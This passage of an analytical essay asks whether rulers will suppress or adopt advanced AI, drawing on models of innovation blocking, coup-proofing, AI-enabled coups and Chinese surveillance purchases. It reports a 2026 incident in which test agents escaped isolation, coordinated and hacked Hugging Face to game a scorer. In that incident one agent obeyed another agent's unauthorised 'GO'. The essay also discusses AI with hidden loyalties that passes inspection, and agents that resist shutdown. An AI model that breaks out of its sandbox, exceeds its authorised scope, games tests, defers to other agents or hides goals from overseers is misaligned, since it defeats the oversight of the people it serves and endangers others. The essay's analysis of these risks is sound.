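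This makes the dispute between Fearon and Aschenbrenner over AI important to rulers as well as generals. If nuclear weapons would still protect a country whose rival had superintelligence, as Fearon thinks, a nuclear-armed ruler who feared AI at home could block it without leaving the country exposed to that rival. If Aschenbrenner is right that a lead of a year or two would be decisive, blocking AI would put the country at the rival's mercy.

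### Railways and revolution

Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to interpret the spread of industry in the nineteenth century. The Habsburg Empire is the clearest case of a government blocking it. Emperor Francis I and his officials feared that factories would create a working class that would revolt. When Francis received plans for a steam railway, he rejected them "lest revolution might come into the country". The empire built its first steam line only after he died in 1835, and his successors largely kept his policy until the revolutions of 1848.

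Russia built one railway line under Nicholas I, who reigned from 1825 to 1855. Historians quoted by Acemoglu and Robinson say the state feared that industry would gather discontented workers in the cities and that railways would let them move around. Russia industrialized slowly as a result. On a scale where Britain's industrial output per head in 1900 is 100, estimates show Britain rising from 16 to 64 between 1800 and 1860, while Russia rose from 6 to 8.

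Then Russia lost the Crimean War. The next tsar, Alexander II, concluded that backward technology left the country open to attack, so he built railways, freed the serfs and reformed the courts. Industry grew quickly, and so did political unrest in the cities, which led to the revolution of 1905.

Britain's landowners controlled politics before 1850 and did little to bring about the industrial revolution, but they did not resist it. The House of Lords protected their interests, and they gave up power slowly, through electoral reforms in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Acemoglu and Robinson count them as entrenched. In Germany, the Junkers, the landed nobility of the east, opposed factories in the first half of the nineteenth century because they feared socialism. After 1848 they gradually formed an alliance with industrialists that kept the Junkers in power, and an index of German industrial output per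 head rose from 15 in 1860 to 85 in 1913.

Japan's rulers had almost prohibited overseas trade, but they changed course after Britain defeated China in 1842 and an American fleet arrived in Tokyo Bay in 1853. The government that took over in 1868 industrialised fast. To stay in control, it broke the power of the great lords and left much of industry to a few wealthy families close to the state. In the model's terms, Japan's leaders adopted the technology while reducing the damage it could do to their own position.

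These cases are better evidence for the motive than for the model. Francis himself gave fear of revolution as his reason. How secure each ruler was is much harder to judge, and Acemoglu and Robinson had no independent measure of it. Nicholas appointed every minister personally and no policy went ahead without his agreement, so if Russia had industrialised early, a historian could have called him entrenched and counted Russia as support for the theory. Austria changed its policy after a revolution at home, so its case is weak evidence about foreign threats. Acemoglu and Robinson call their interpretations speculative and say that more conclusive evidence would need statistical tests.

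The Russian case also depends on timing. Russia had just lost a war because of its military weakness, while the revolution came half a century later, in the reign of Alexander's grandson. Most rulers would address the military weakness first. A ruler who expected AI to endanger him within five years and foreign armies within twenty would have reason to address the threat from AI first.

Prussia, the largest of the German states, took a middle course between adopting new technology and blocking it. Before the 1850s its government was interested only in industry with military uses, and it was suspicious of railways and most other innovations. A ruler today might similarly fund AI for the army and keep it from everyone else. That may be feasible for a program that guides missiles, but it would be harder with a human-level agent, because an agent that can plan a military campaign could also run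 a company or organise an opposition party.

### A simpler example

The same reasoning can be followed without α, μ and γ, using invented numbers. Suppose holding office is worth 100 to a ruler and an innovation would add 20. He multiplies the value of office by his chance of keeping it.

| Ruler | Chance of survival if he blocks | Chance if he adopts | Value of blocking | Value of adopting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
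| Insecure | 0.9 | 0.6 | 90 | 72 |
| Insecure, with a foreign threat | 0.7 | 0.6 | 70 | 72 |
| Entrenched | 0.9 | 0.85 | 90 | 102 |
| In open competition | 0.3 | 0.28 | 30 | 33.6 |

The insecure ruler blocks the innovation because his safety is worth more to him than the extra 20. He would adopt it if a foreign threat cut his chance of survival as a blocker by more than a fifth, from 0.9 to below 0.72, assuming that the innovation protects him completely from the foreigner. If the threat also lowers his chance of survival after adopting, from 0.6 to 0.54, he adopts only if his chance as a blocker falls by more than 28 per cent. He would also adopt without any foreign threat if the innovation added more than 50.

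An entrenched ruler adopts new technology because he risks little by doing so. A ruler facing open competition also adopts it, because he will probably lose office whatever he does and the technology brings him money until then.

In this example, the type of government matters less than how much safety the ruler would lose by adopting, although people who expect rulers to suppress AI often say that dictators would do it first. A dictator whose officers, police and party are all loyal is in the third row, and he has less reason to block than an elected president who has found a way to avoid serious elections but isn't sure it will last.

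### Armies kept weak on purpose

Railways and factories add to military power only indirectly, but rulers have also weakened their own armies directly to stay in office. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) examines how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria protected their governments from their own officers. All three put relatives, or members of a trusted religious or ethnic group, in the posts that matter most in a coup. They built a second armed force alongside the regular army and set up several security agencies to watch the soldiers and one another. They also encouraged professional skill in the regular army, and they paid for all of these measures.

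Quinlivan counts 55 coup attempts in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, about half of them successful. He counts fifteen successful coups in Syria alone between 1949 and 1970, though McMahon and Slantchev give a lower figure, at least eight from 1950 to 1970. Hafez al-Assad then took power in Syria, and Saddam Hussein became president of Iraq in 1979. Both were still in office when Quinlivan wrote, although both had lost wars.

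Quinlivan argues that Iraq and Syria accepted serious limits on what their armed forces could do because their leaders kept diverting resources to protect themselves. Trusted men were also scarce. The Alawites, the religious minority on which Assad relied, made up about 12 per cent of Syrians. If every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, there would have been 13.7 of them for every 1,000 inhabitants, whereas keeping order in a conflict like Northern Ireland's could take 20 per 1,000. A community would need more than 70,000 people, and would have to send every man of that age, to fill the lower ranks of a single division with about 10,000 men. A ruler who wants a large army must therefore arm people he doesn't trust, which is one reason obedient machines might appeal to him.

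Scholars disagree about how much coup-proofing protects rulers. Powell (2017), in *Leader survival strategies*, reviews several studies which found that setting armed bodies against one another makes coups less likely. He adds that this arrangement causes the most trouble when a leader is reluctant to send his protectors away from the capital. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which uses data from the Middle East and North Africa between 1950 and 2013, reports that coups became rarer but that a ruler's risk of being overthrown in one over a long time in office stayed high. If coup-proofing mostly delays coups, rulers have given up military strength for less protection than they hoped, but their willingness to give it up is still evidence about their priorities.

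Those priorities can shift. In *The Dictator's Army*, Talmadge compares North with South Vietnam and Iran with Iraq during their wars. She argues that authoritarian governments in serious danger of a coup tend to adopt practices that waste their military power, while those without that danger, and with ambitious aims abroad, can fight about as effectively as democracies are supposed to. Saddam's government fit both patterns at different times. In *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, Talmadge (2013) found that Iraqi forces became quite effective late in the 1980–1988 war with Iran, and she traces the improvement to a change in how Saddam saw the threats around him.

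### The guardianship dilemma

Rulers coup-proof their armies because of what political scientists call the guardianship dilemma, which is that an army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. The usual view is that a foreign threat makes this worse, because the ruler needs a larger army, which is more dangerous to him. McMahon and Slantchev argue that this view leaves out what happens after a coup, when the general who seized power still has to fight the foreign enemy himself.

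In McMahon and Slantchev's model, the ruler chooses a general and decides how many troops and weapons to give him. The general either stays loyal or attempts a coup. Then an outside enemy, either a foreign army or a rebel force, attacks whoever is in charge. Each side's odds in a fight depend on its relative strength. For their graphs, McMahon and Slantchev set the value of ruling at 1, the value of serving loyally at 0.25 and the cost of attempting a coup at 0.30.

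If the army is four times as strong as the ruler's guard, a coup succeeds with probability 0.8. Against an enemy only as strong as the guard, the army also wins with probability 0.8. The coup is then worth 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.34 to the general and loyalty is worth 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, so he attempts the coup. Against an enemy as strong as the army, the army wins with probability 0.5. The coup is then worth 0.1 and loyalty 0.125, so he stays loyal. He switches from a coup to loyalty when the enemy is about 3.3 times as strong as the guard.

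A ruler who knows how serious the threat is can therefore avoid a coup altogether. He can give the army everything it needs if the threat is grave, or keep it weaker than the enemy warrants if the threat is moderate and accept a greater risk of defeat. McMahon and Slantchev give the example of Muammar Qaddafi of Libya, who deliberately limited his army. He had come to power in a coup himself and faced only moderate foreign threats for most of his 42 years in office. Saddam relaxed his controls when Iraq was fighting Iran for survival.

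In this model, coups happen only when the general knows more about the enemy than the ruler does. A ruler who overestimates the danger arms a general who can see that there is little to fear from abroad. If he underestimates it, he is safe from the general but badly prepared for the enemy. McMahon and Slantchev cite studies that found coups less common during wars and international crises, which fits the model. They don't treat this as proof, because there are other possible explanations. Officers at the front, for instance, may have fewer chances to plot.

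The model can also help predict how a ruler would treat an AI commander. Many scholars think that rulers prefer loyal mediocrities to brilliant generals. McMahon and Slantchev disagree. They argue that a ruler gets competence for free but has to pay for weapons, so he does better to hire the ablest general and give him fewer resources. A ruler who followed this advice would buy the most capable AI agent and limit its access to drones, money and communications. He would also want his own way of judging the foreign threat, since an agent that prepared all his intelligence would be in the same position as the well-informed general.

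The record of coup-proofing supports a limited version of the case for suppression. Rulers have often put their own safety ahead of military strength, even with enemies on the border. But they usually protected themselves by dividing the army or keeping it short of weapons. Very few went without an army, and McMahon and Slantchev's examples are Costa Rica and some remote island states such as Kiribati and Samoa.

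### When the technology is the rival

In both models, another human replaces the ruler by using the technology or the army. Some of the conclusions change if AI itself might take power.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a new ruler always adopts the innovation that endangered his predecessor, because it now brings him revenue. An AI that could remove any ruler would endanger the new one just as much, so he might block it too. Citizens who wanted the AI would then gain nothing by changing rulers, and strong political competition would no longer push rulers to adopt it. Nineteenth-century manufacturers could expect to gain from the changes that emperors feared, but the ruler, his generals and the opposition leader would all have the same reason to keep such an AI out.

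The conclusion that rulers accept any innovation that doubles output also fails, because it assumes they have at least an even chance of keeping office afterwards. In the simpler example, a ruler who thought that adopting AI would leave him a one-in-ten chance of keeping office would refuse it unless it added more than 800 to an office worth 100. But he would have to believe the danger was real. Habsburg officials had watched the French Revolution and knew what they feared, whereas no ruler has yet seen AI bring down another ruler.

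McMahon and Slantchev's general stays loyal because he has a comfortable position to lose and because he would have to face the foreign enemy himself. Neither reason may apply to an AI. A foreign threat that would keep an ambitious officer loyal might not change an AI's behaviour unless the AI had a stake in the country's survival, for example because it ran on data centres there.

A domestic ban also does less for a ruler who fears the AI itself. Francis could keep railways out of his empire, and a railway in England posed little danger to his throne. But an AI that escaped its makers' control abroad could threaten a ruler who had banned it as much as one who had built it. If he can't stop other countries from building such a system, a ban helps him only as far as it makes one less likely to exist anywhere. That is a much stronger reason for a ban in Washington or Beijing, whose laboratories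 might build one, than in a country with no prospect of doing so.

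## The case that rulers want obedient machines in place of soldiers and officials

Hafez al-Assad trusted too few people to fill the army he needed. Most rulers have a similar problem. They can't collect taxes or put down a riot alone, so they need officers and officials, who may refuse an order, carry it out badly or join a plot. A machine that obeyed only the ruler would make him less dependent on them. If advanced AI could be such a machine, a ruler who puts his own power first has a reason to pay for it.

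The blocking argument is based on the same motive but leads to the opposite prediction, because it assumes that new technology weakens a ruler. Acemoglu and Robinson require γ to be at least 1, which excludes any innovation that makes him safer. If γ could fall below 1, their ruler would never block an innovation, since adopting it would increase both his revenue and his security.

A ruler might even buy robot police at a loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that holding office is worth 100 to him and that he has a 0.7 chance of keeping it. A robot police force would cost him 10, leaving office worth 90, and raise his chance of keeping it to 0.85. His expected value is 70 without the force and 0.85 × 90 = 76.5 with it, so he buys it. He would pay up to about 17.6. The fear that leads a ruler to refuse a profitable railway could therefore also lead him to buy robots that lose him money.

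### Machines loyal to one person

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a few people could use AI to seize power. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, published the report in April 2025. The report is about AI that is better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. No such system existed when the report came out.

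More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but established democracies rarely face even an attempt. Forethought attributes this to soldiers' loyalty to democratic institutions and their expectation that their comrades are loyal too. Robots that obeyed the head of state would remove that obstacle to a coup. He wouldn't have to automate the whole army, because plotters have sometimes succeeded with a few battalions when they could keep the rest from intervening.

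In a country with working courts, robots would probably come to obey the head of state through his ordinary authority. He is often commander-in-chief, so he has a respectable reason to ask that weapons follow his orders. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army buys robots in a hurry during a crisis with a rival power. The developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. Obedient machines are useful even to a head of state who isn't planning a coup, in ministries as well as in the army, because officials can leak, resign or stall.

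Forethought recommends that developers train AI to refuse illegal orders, that armies divide command so that no one person controls enough machines for a coup, and that armies buy from several suppliers. The first recommendation is difficult because a robot would have to judge what is legal, perhaps during a constitutional crisis in which the president and the courts disagree, and generals may not want weapons that can refuse orders. The recommendations are also meant for democracies. In a dictatorship, the dictator would have to impose these limits on their own power.

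A dictator faces a different obstacle because he needs people to install the machines. Forethought points out that a ruler with a loyal AI workforce could replace even the allies who helped him take power. Officers who foresee this have a reason to obstruct the project while they are still armed. The ruler can promise to keep them on, but nobody could hold him to it once the machines were in place. He might overcome their resistance by automating slowly and starting with units whose officers have few allies.

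### Machines loyal to somebody else

A machine can also serve one person while appearing to serve another. A developer could train a system to pass every test, work well for the army that buys it, and then obey an order from somebody outside the chain of command. Researchers have built simple demonstrations of AI that hides a goal until it can act on it. In 2025, Forethought judged that such deception was still easy to discover, and that nobody could build it into a leading system without many colleagues noticing.

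That would change if AI became good enough at concealment to get past inspectors and also did most AI research, so that the plot needed few human accomplices. The head of a company could then tell obedient research systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to its successors. One of these might eventually design weapons for the army. Forethought considers company leaders the most likely culprits, but also mentions government officials, senior employees and foreign adversaries.

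Independent auditors could look for hidden loyalties if companies gave them the training data, the code and access to the system's inner workings. Companies could also tighten security against their own executives, though this would mean asking executives to restrict themselves. Audits work best when several developers have similar abilities, because a developer far ahead of the others may be the only organisation competent to inspect its own system.

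Hidden loyalties give a sitting ruler a strong reason to fear AI that other people build. In another of Forethought's scenarios, the US government gathers all frontier AI work into a single project under one director. He replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him and has it make every later system secretly loyal to him. The armed forces deploy drones and tanks that those systems designed. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, combat robots surround the White House and the director declares himself head of state.

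The president in that story paid for obedient machines, as this case predicts, and they removed him. A ruler can't write the code himself, so instead of depending on thousands of officers, he depends on whoever controls the training. Those people are easier to watch because there are fewer of them, but any one of them might be able to seize power. A ruler used to coup-proofing would probably set rival developers to check one another, just as he keeps a second army. He might also shut down private laboratories that he couldn't inspect. If his country has to import its AI, a foreign government could secretly control it, so he might forbid his army to use the best systems on the market.

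The same ruler could therefore fund advanced AI projects under his control and suppress the rest, so an outsider who looked at only one of these policies would misjudge his position on AI.

### The best AI for a few people

The third danger that Forethought describes arises when a few people have sole use of AI systems far better than anyone else's, even if no army has adopted AI. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of a human-level system, provided that each copy used computing power as efficiently as a brain. Someone who controlled these copies could have them design drones and build them in secret, or hack into an army's existing machines. They could also use the copies for conventional politics, asking which opponents to prosecute, which legal loopholes to use and how to win the next election by a landslide.

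Executives and senior officials are most likely to get this kind of access. Rising costs and automated research may leave only one or two leading projects. Security rules in those projects would keep dangerous abilities away from ordinary staff, but the person in charge could demand an exemption. A head of state could also demand one on grounds of national security.

Forethought would counter this by sharing strong AI with several companies, auditors and branches of government, requiring developers to disclose what their systems can do, and overseeing weapons research closely. It also advises against merging all AI work into one national project unless some other risk makes that necessary. These proposals conflict with the argument for racing. A government that wants a long lead over its rivals will want secrecy and concentrated computing power, and both make it easier for a few insiders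 to keep the best AI to themselves.

These scenarios show how a coup could happen, but they are poor evidence of how likely one is. A much simpler technology provides better evidence about whether autocratic governments buy AI for political control and what they get for their money.

### What the Chinese police bought

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied facial recognition in China. They collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from an international news database, and nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They matched the contracts to 7,837 firms that make facial-recognition software and identified about 28,000 contracts with the police and other security agencies.

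Local security agencies bought more of the software after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, the level of government below a province, rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Judging by the averages in the paper, an increase of roughly 18 incidents was followed by about 0.7 more contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 per prefecture each quarter.

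A fast-growing city might have more protests and a bigger police budget for unrelated reasons. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest on a given day but has little to do with a city's demand for technology. They predicted where unrest would break out using 18 weather measurements and whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. They then looked at the purchases that followed this predicted unrest. The effect of unrest on purchases was larger, at about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

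They used the weather again to test whether the software worked. In prefectures whose past purchases were one standard deviation higher, weather that favours unrest had about a quarter less effect on it. Where the police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the reduction was at least half, though cameras alone did not suppress unrest. Similar software used by public hospitals, banks and schools had no clear effect, which makes it less likely that the result arises simply because well-run cities buy more technology and have fewer protests. This is still one of the paper's less certain results, because in two of its four main versions the estimate for the software passes only the loosest of the usual tests of statistical significance.

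Police departments that bought the software hired fewer people a year later, and more of their recruits worked at desks rather than on patrol. That is a small step towards replacing people with machines. In *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, Barez, Friend and colleagues (2025) list the lack of a human in the loop as one of the features of surveillance AI that strengthen authoritarian power.

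The suppliers also benefited. Two years after winning its first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a firm had released about ten more software products than Beraja and colleagues would otherwise have expected, an increase of 48.6 per cent. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. These firms also became three times as likely to start exporting, and firms without contracts showed no sign of losing out. So a government that buys AI to control its citizens may also help the industry grow, which makes it harder to confine the technology to the police.

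These purchases resemble the case in which γ is below 1, because the authorities bought a technology that made them safer. But facial recognition is a narrow tool. It can't refuse an order or plot against anyone, and police still have to make the arrests. Beraja and colleagues caution that China's political stability does not yet depend mainly on AI.

### The digital dictator's dilemma

Repression can spoil the data used to train repressive AI. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). People who fear punishment hide what they think, so their posts contain few examples of real dissent for a system to learn from. As repression increases, the system gets worse at recognising dissent.

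Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, describes how Yang tested this. Yang scored ten million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo with a model that a Chinese social media company had built to detect politically sensitive content. He then simulated training a censor's AI on different data. Adding more posts from censored Chinese sites hardly helped, but adding Chinese-language Twitter posts on similar subjects improved accuracy significantly, because people on Twitter had written things they would not risk on Weibo.

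In a later version of the work, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang reports that accuracy falls as repression rises, especially in political crises, when a ruler most needs to know what people are saying. Free countries can provide some of the missing data, but Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the coded language people use on Weibo may look nothing like posts on Western sites, so foreign data is only partly useful.

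In 2018, six years before *Nexus*, Harari claimed that AI could turn an autocrat's central control of information from a handicap into an advantage. Farrell replied that autocracies produce bad data for political reasons. Local officials falsify figures when their careers depend on them, and an algorithm that learns from false figures will repeat the errors.

Yang's evidence is compatible with that of Beraja and colleagues because people can stop posting their opinions but can't easily change their faces. A government may therefore be able to identify yesterday's protesters but still misjudge how many people will protest tomorrow.

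Better data would not remove every error. A system that estimates how dangerous people are needs a threshold for action, and Lian, in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, calls choosing it "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". Suppose 1,000 people in a city of ten million are plotting against the government. A system that catches 90 per cent of plotters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else will pick out 900 plotters and almost 100,000 innocent people. A higher threshold might reduce the number of innocent people flagged to about 10,000 but miss 400 plotters. The lower threshold makes enemies, but raising it leaves enough plotters at large to be a serious threat.

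These problems matter less for an army of human-level agents than for a censor. Robots could clear a square whether or not anyone had predicted the crowd, and their obedience would not depend on citizens' honesty. But a ruler who dismissed his officials would lose sources of information. According to PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, social control in China still relies on neighbourhood committees, local party officials and community police stations. An agent that replaced a local official might report more honestly, since it would have no career to protect, but it would still have to persuade frightened people to talk.

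AI could also help citizens. Truex, in *will ai create permanent dictatorships*, mentions the hope that chatbots will undermine dictatorships because they are difficult to censor. A ruler who took that possibility seriously might ban foreign chatbots while still buying facial recognition for his police.

### When the state no longer needs people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states heed their citizens partly because they depend on them for work and military service. If AI did the work and the fighting, states would lose that reason to heed them. A ruler could then become independent of his people without a coup or a campaign of repression, even if nobody had planned it.

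Forethought compares this to the "resource curse", the tendency of governments that depend on oil or minerals for revenue to become less accountable than those that depend on taxes from their citizens. A government that depended on taxes from AI companies might also become less accountable. Alexander II freed the serfs, as well as building railways, to make Russia strong. He would have had less reason to free them if machines could have worked in his factories and fought in his regiments.

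In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, income from land or oil gives a ruler a reason to block innovation. Income from AI would push him towards adoption instead, because he receives it only if he allows AI. He could also expect to make fewer concessions later, since workers replaced by machines can't put much pressure on him by striking.

The argument has limits. Democracies pay pensions to people who have stopped working, largely because pensioners vote, so citizens can keep some influence as long as elections are fair. The argument is more worrying where citizens' usefulness is their only protection. But even a ruler who no longer needs most people still depends on some of them. If a few AI companies paid most of the taxes and ran most of the army's equipment, their owners would have the power over the ruler that workers and soldiers used to have.

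### Able servants without aims

A ruler who reasons this way wants agents that are as capable as possible but have no aims of their own. This preference fits both the purchases of facial recognition and the fear of hidden loyalties, and it explains why the same ruler might fund one AI project and shut down another. He can get such agents only if capability can exist without autonomy.

A system that matches faces or answers questions about supply routes can be very good at its job without pursuing any goals. But a system that only answers questions can't replace a ruler's officers, because somebody has to act on the answers.

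A ruler could keep his machines dependent on him by approving each decision himself. But if he has 10,000 drones and each needs one decision an hour, he faces 240,000 decisions a day. At a minute each, he can make 720 in a twelve-hour day. He would need more than 300 other people to handle the rest, and any of them could refuse or conspire. If he gives the job to another AI to avoid relying on them, he has to accept some autonomy in the machines, because that AI must act for long periods without his direction.

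A ruler needs an AI agent to have autonomy over means, not ends. A loyal general chooses his own route to a city but doesn't choose which country to invade, and an agent could in principle work the same way. Means and ends are harder to keep separate over time. An agent ordered to keep a ruler in office has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off and to gather whatever resources might help. If the ruler grew old and wanted to negotiate his retirement, the agent might obstruct him because it was still following the order he gave ten years earlier.

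The ruler would also have trouble checking whether the AI was really obedient. An agent that was hiding its own aims might behave exactly like one that had none for as long as the ruler could punish disobedience. Forethought notes that someone could stage a successful coup with AI that only seemed loyal, and then lose power to it.

Citizens would be safer with robots that refuse to fire on peaceful crowds. Such a robot has, in a limited sense, an aim of its own, and a ruler would regard its refusal as a defect. If he believed engineers could remove the defect without creating something worse, he would fund human-level agents. Otherwise, he would probably buy more cameras and keep his officers.

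## Whether a ruler or commander could keep control of human-level agents

A ruler who wants to stay in power may build human-level agents if he expects them to obey, or block them if he doesn't. People who disagree about what rulers will do may therefore be disagreeing about whether engineers can make these agents obedient.

A ruler acts on the control he expects to have, and he may overestimate it. In the example of the robot police force, buying the robots raised the expected value of his office from 70 to 76.5. If he could also lose control of the robots, and lose office as a result, buying is still the better choice as long as the chance of this is below about 8.5 per cent. If the chance is really 20 per cent, buying reduces the expected value to about 61, so he should keep his officers. But if his advisers estimate the chance at 2 per cent, he expects about 75 and buys the robots.

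Even if rulers' estimates of the risk of losing control were right on average, the first armies of agents would tend to belong to the rulers who had most underestimated it. Suppose ten rulers examine the same robots, the true risk is 20 per cent, and their estimates range from 5 to 35 per cent. Most refuse to buy the robots, but the one who estimated 5 per cent buys them. More cautious neighbours would then have to decide how to respond.

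### The intrusion into Hugging Face

No army is known to have put a human-level agent in charge of a campaign, so the closest evidence comes from the companies that build the most capable models. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It meant to keep the agents offline and isolated from one another, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found ways to communicate and get online. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and into parts of OpenAI's own research network.

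OpenAI invited outside investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent acted as organiser, handing out hundreds of assignments, though nobody had put it in charge.

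The agents were trying to get passing scores on their tasks. Some of the tasks were impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident. Instead of reporting failure, the agents looked for ways to satisfy the automatic scorer, and Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Most of the agents already had the answer it required but wrongly believed it would also check how they had found it, and the whole effort did not improve their scores.

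One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems went beyond its instructions, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on without checking whether the other had any authority to give the order. This should worry any commander, because a soldier who did the same would be dangerous however loyal he was. Other agents refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical", so the limits that OpenAI had tried to teach its models held in some cases. But a commander could not have known in advance which agents would refuse.

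On 30 July, Anthropic, another leading developer, disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that it had configured wrongly, some of them as early as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). These errors make it harder to tell how much of the fault was disobedience, because the models may have had more freedom than anyone intended.

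In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reuters reported the decision in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), relying on the Wall Street Journal. Encouragingly, OpenAI found the fault before releasing the model to the public. But the decision came two months after the Hugging Face intrusion, when OpenAI had strong reason to be working on obedience, which suggests that the problem is hard to fix quickly. A company can delay a product and lose some revenue, but an army that was losing a war might field the same model because it thought an agent that usually obeys was better than none.

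### Disobedience without ambition

None of these agents tried to take political power. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account, quoted by Fortune (2026), said the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". The agents behaved more like an officer who, when told to capture a hill, marches through a neutral country to reach it. He might start a war that nobody wanted, but he isn't trying to overthrow his government. The incidents therefore give more reason for concern to a general than to a dictator whose main fear is losing office.

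A dictator might hope to protect himself by buying agents from rival suppliers and keeping them apart, as he would divide his army. In July, agents that OpenAI had tried to keep apart found one another within hours and began sharing out the work. Those agents belonged to one company and had similar tasks, so agents from rival suppliers might cooperate less readily. But a ruler who relied on keeping them apart would need evidence that they wouldn't cooperate, and nobody has yet provided it.

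A more confident ruler could reply that OpenAI was careless. It ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have, and it had asked the agents to hack. When it later repeated such tests with ChatGPT's instructions and software, the agents' tendency to break into surrounding systems could fall more than 100-fold. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that judgement in hindsight, knowing what the system had to catch, but it suggests that better supervision would have helped a great deal.

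Even safeguards that make agents 100 times less likely to break their limits may not be enough for an army. Suppose, using invented figures, that one agent in ten breaks its limits without safeguards and one in 1,000 does so with them. In an army of 100,000 agents, 100 would still break their limits. If they acted separately, officers could probably contain the damage. In July, however, a single agent set up the main message board that about 1,200 agents eventually used, so a problem can start with far fewer agents than it ends up involving.

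The outside investigation also had limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they examined. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, though they say these agents are often unreliable. They did not examine the earlier incidents during training. METR has since called for fuller inquiries into cases like these. One question The Decoder lists for such inquiries is whether an agent would have done something more serious in other circumstances, which is what a ruler deciding whether to arm agents would most need to know.

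### What US rules require of commanders

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its rules for machines that choose their own targets, in 2012, well before agents of this kind existed, and revised it in 2023. The first version defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

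The Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A weapon that can't finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or get further input from an operator before continuing. By contrast, the agents in the July tests rarely gave up on tasks they could not complete. The directive also requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the forces receive them.

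*DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) says that anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. A commander therefore can't excuse an unlawful attack by saying that the machine chose the target.

The directive does not require a person to approve every shot. Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense and other reporters at the time that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon. Pentagon officials sometimes describe it as stricter. One told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is hard to reconcile with the directive's definition, which covers weapons that can attack without an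 operator.

These rules may soon change. On 5 June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending in late July (Tan 2026, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*), and the 2023 text applies until it is replaced. The Pentagon's manual on choosing targets, revised in April, points towards more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the new version envisages AI starting actions while people monitor it, and accepts that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". A Senate defence bill would have forbidden using AI to decide on a nuclear launch and written some of the directive's testing rules into law.

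The directive suits missiles better than human-level agents because it governs weapon systems, and an agent that planned a campaign and assigned units to it might never select a target itself. NOTUS points out that the directive also lacks specific testing rules for AI. CSIS proposes treating the software that combines sensor data, picks targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system, which would close part of the gap in coverage.

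The Pentagon's directive also restrains officers more than it restrains the president, who can order the Pentagon to rewrite it, as Trump did. It offers some protection against a faulty weapon or a reckless colonel, but very little against a head of state who wants machines that obey only him.

### Do armed services resist machines that replace their people?

Officers don't always want the machines that their political leaders want. A common claim is that armed services resist machines that would displace their own members, especially pilots. Robert Gates, then the US defence secretary, gave this claim some support in 2008 when he complained that getting more surveillance aircraft, many of them drones, to Iraq and Afghanistan had been "like pulling teeth".

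An officer may object because he doubts that the machine works or because it threatens his career, but he will give the first reason in public either way. His later behavior is better evidence of his motive. Good test results should reduce his opposition if he is worried about reliability, but may increase it if he is worried about his career. In the second case, he should become more cooperative when somebody offers him a new post.

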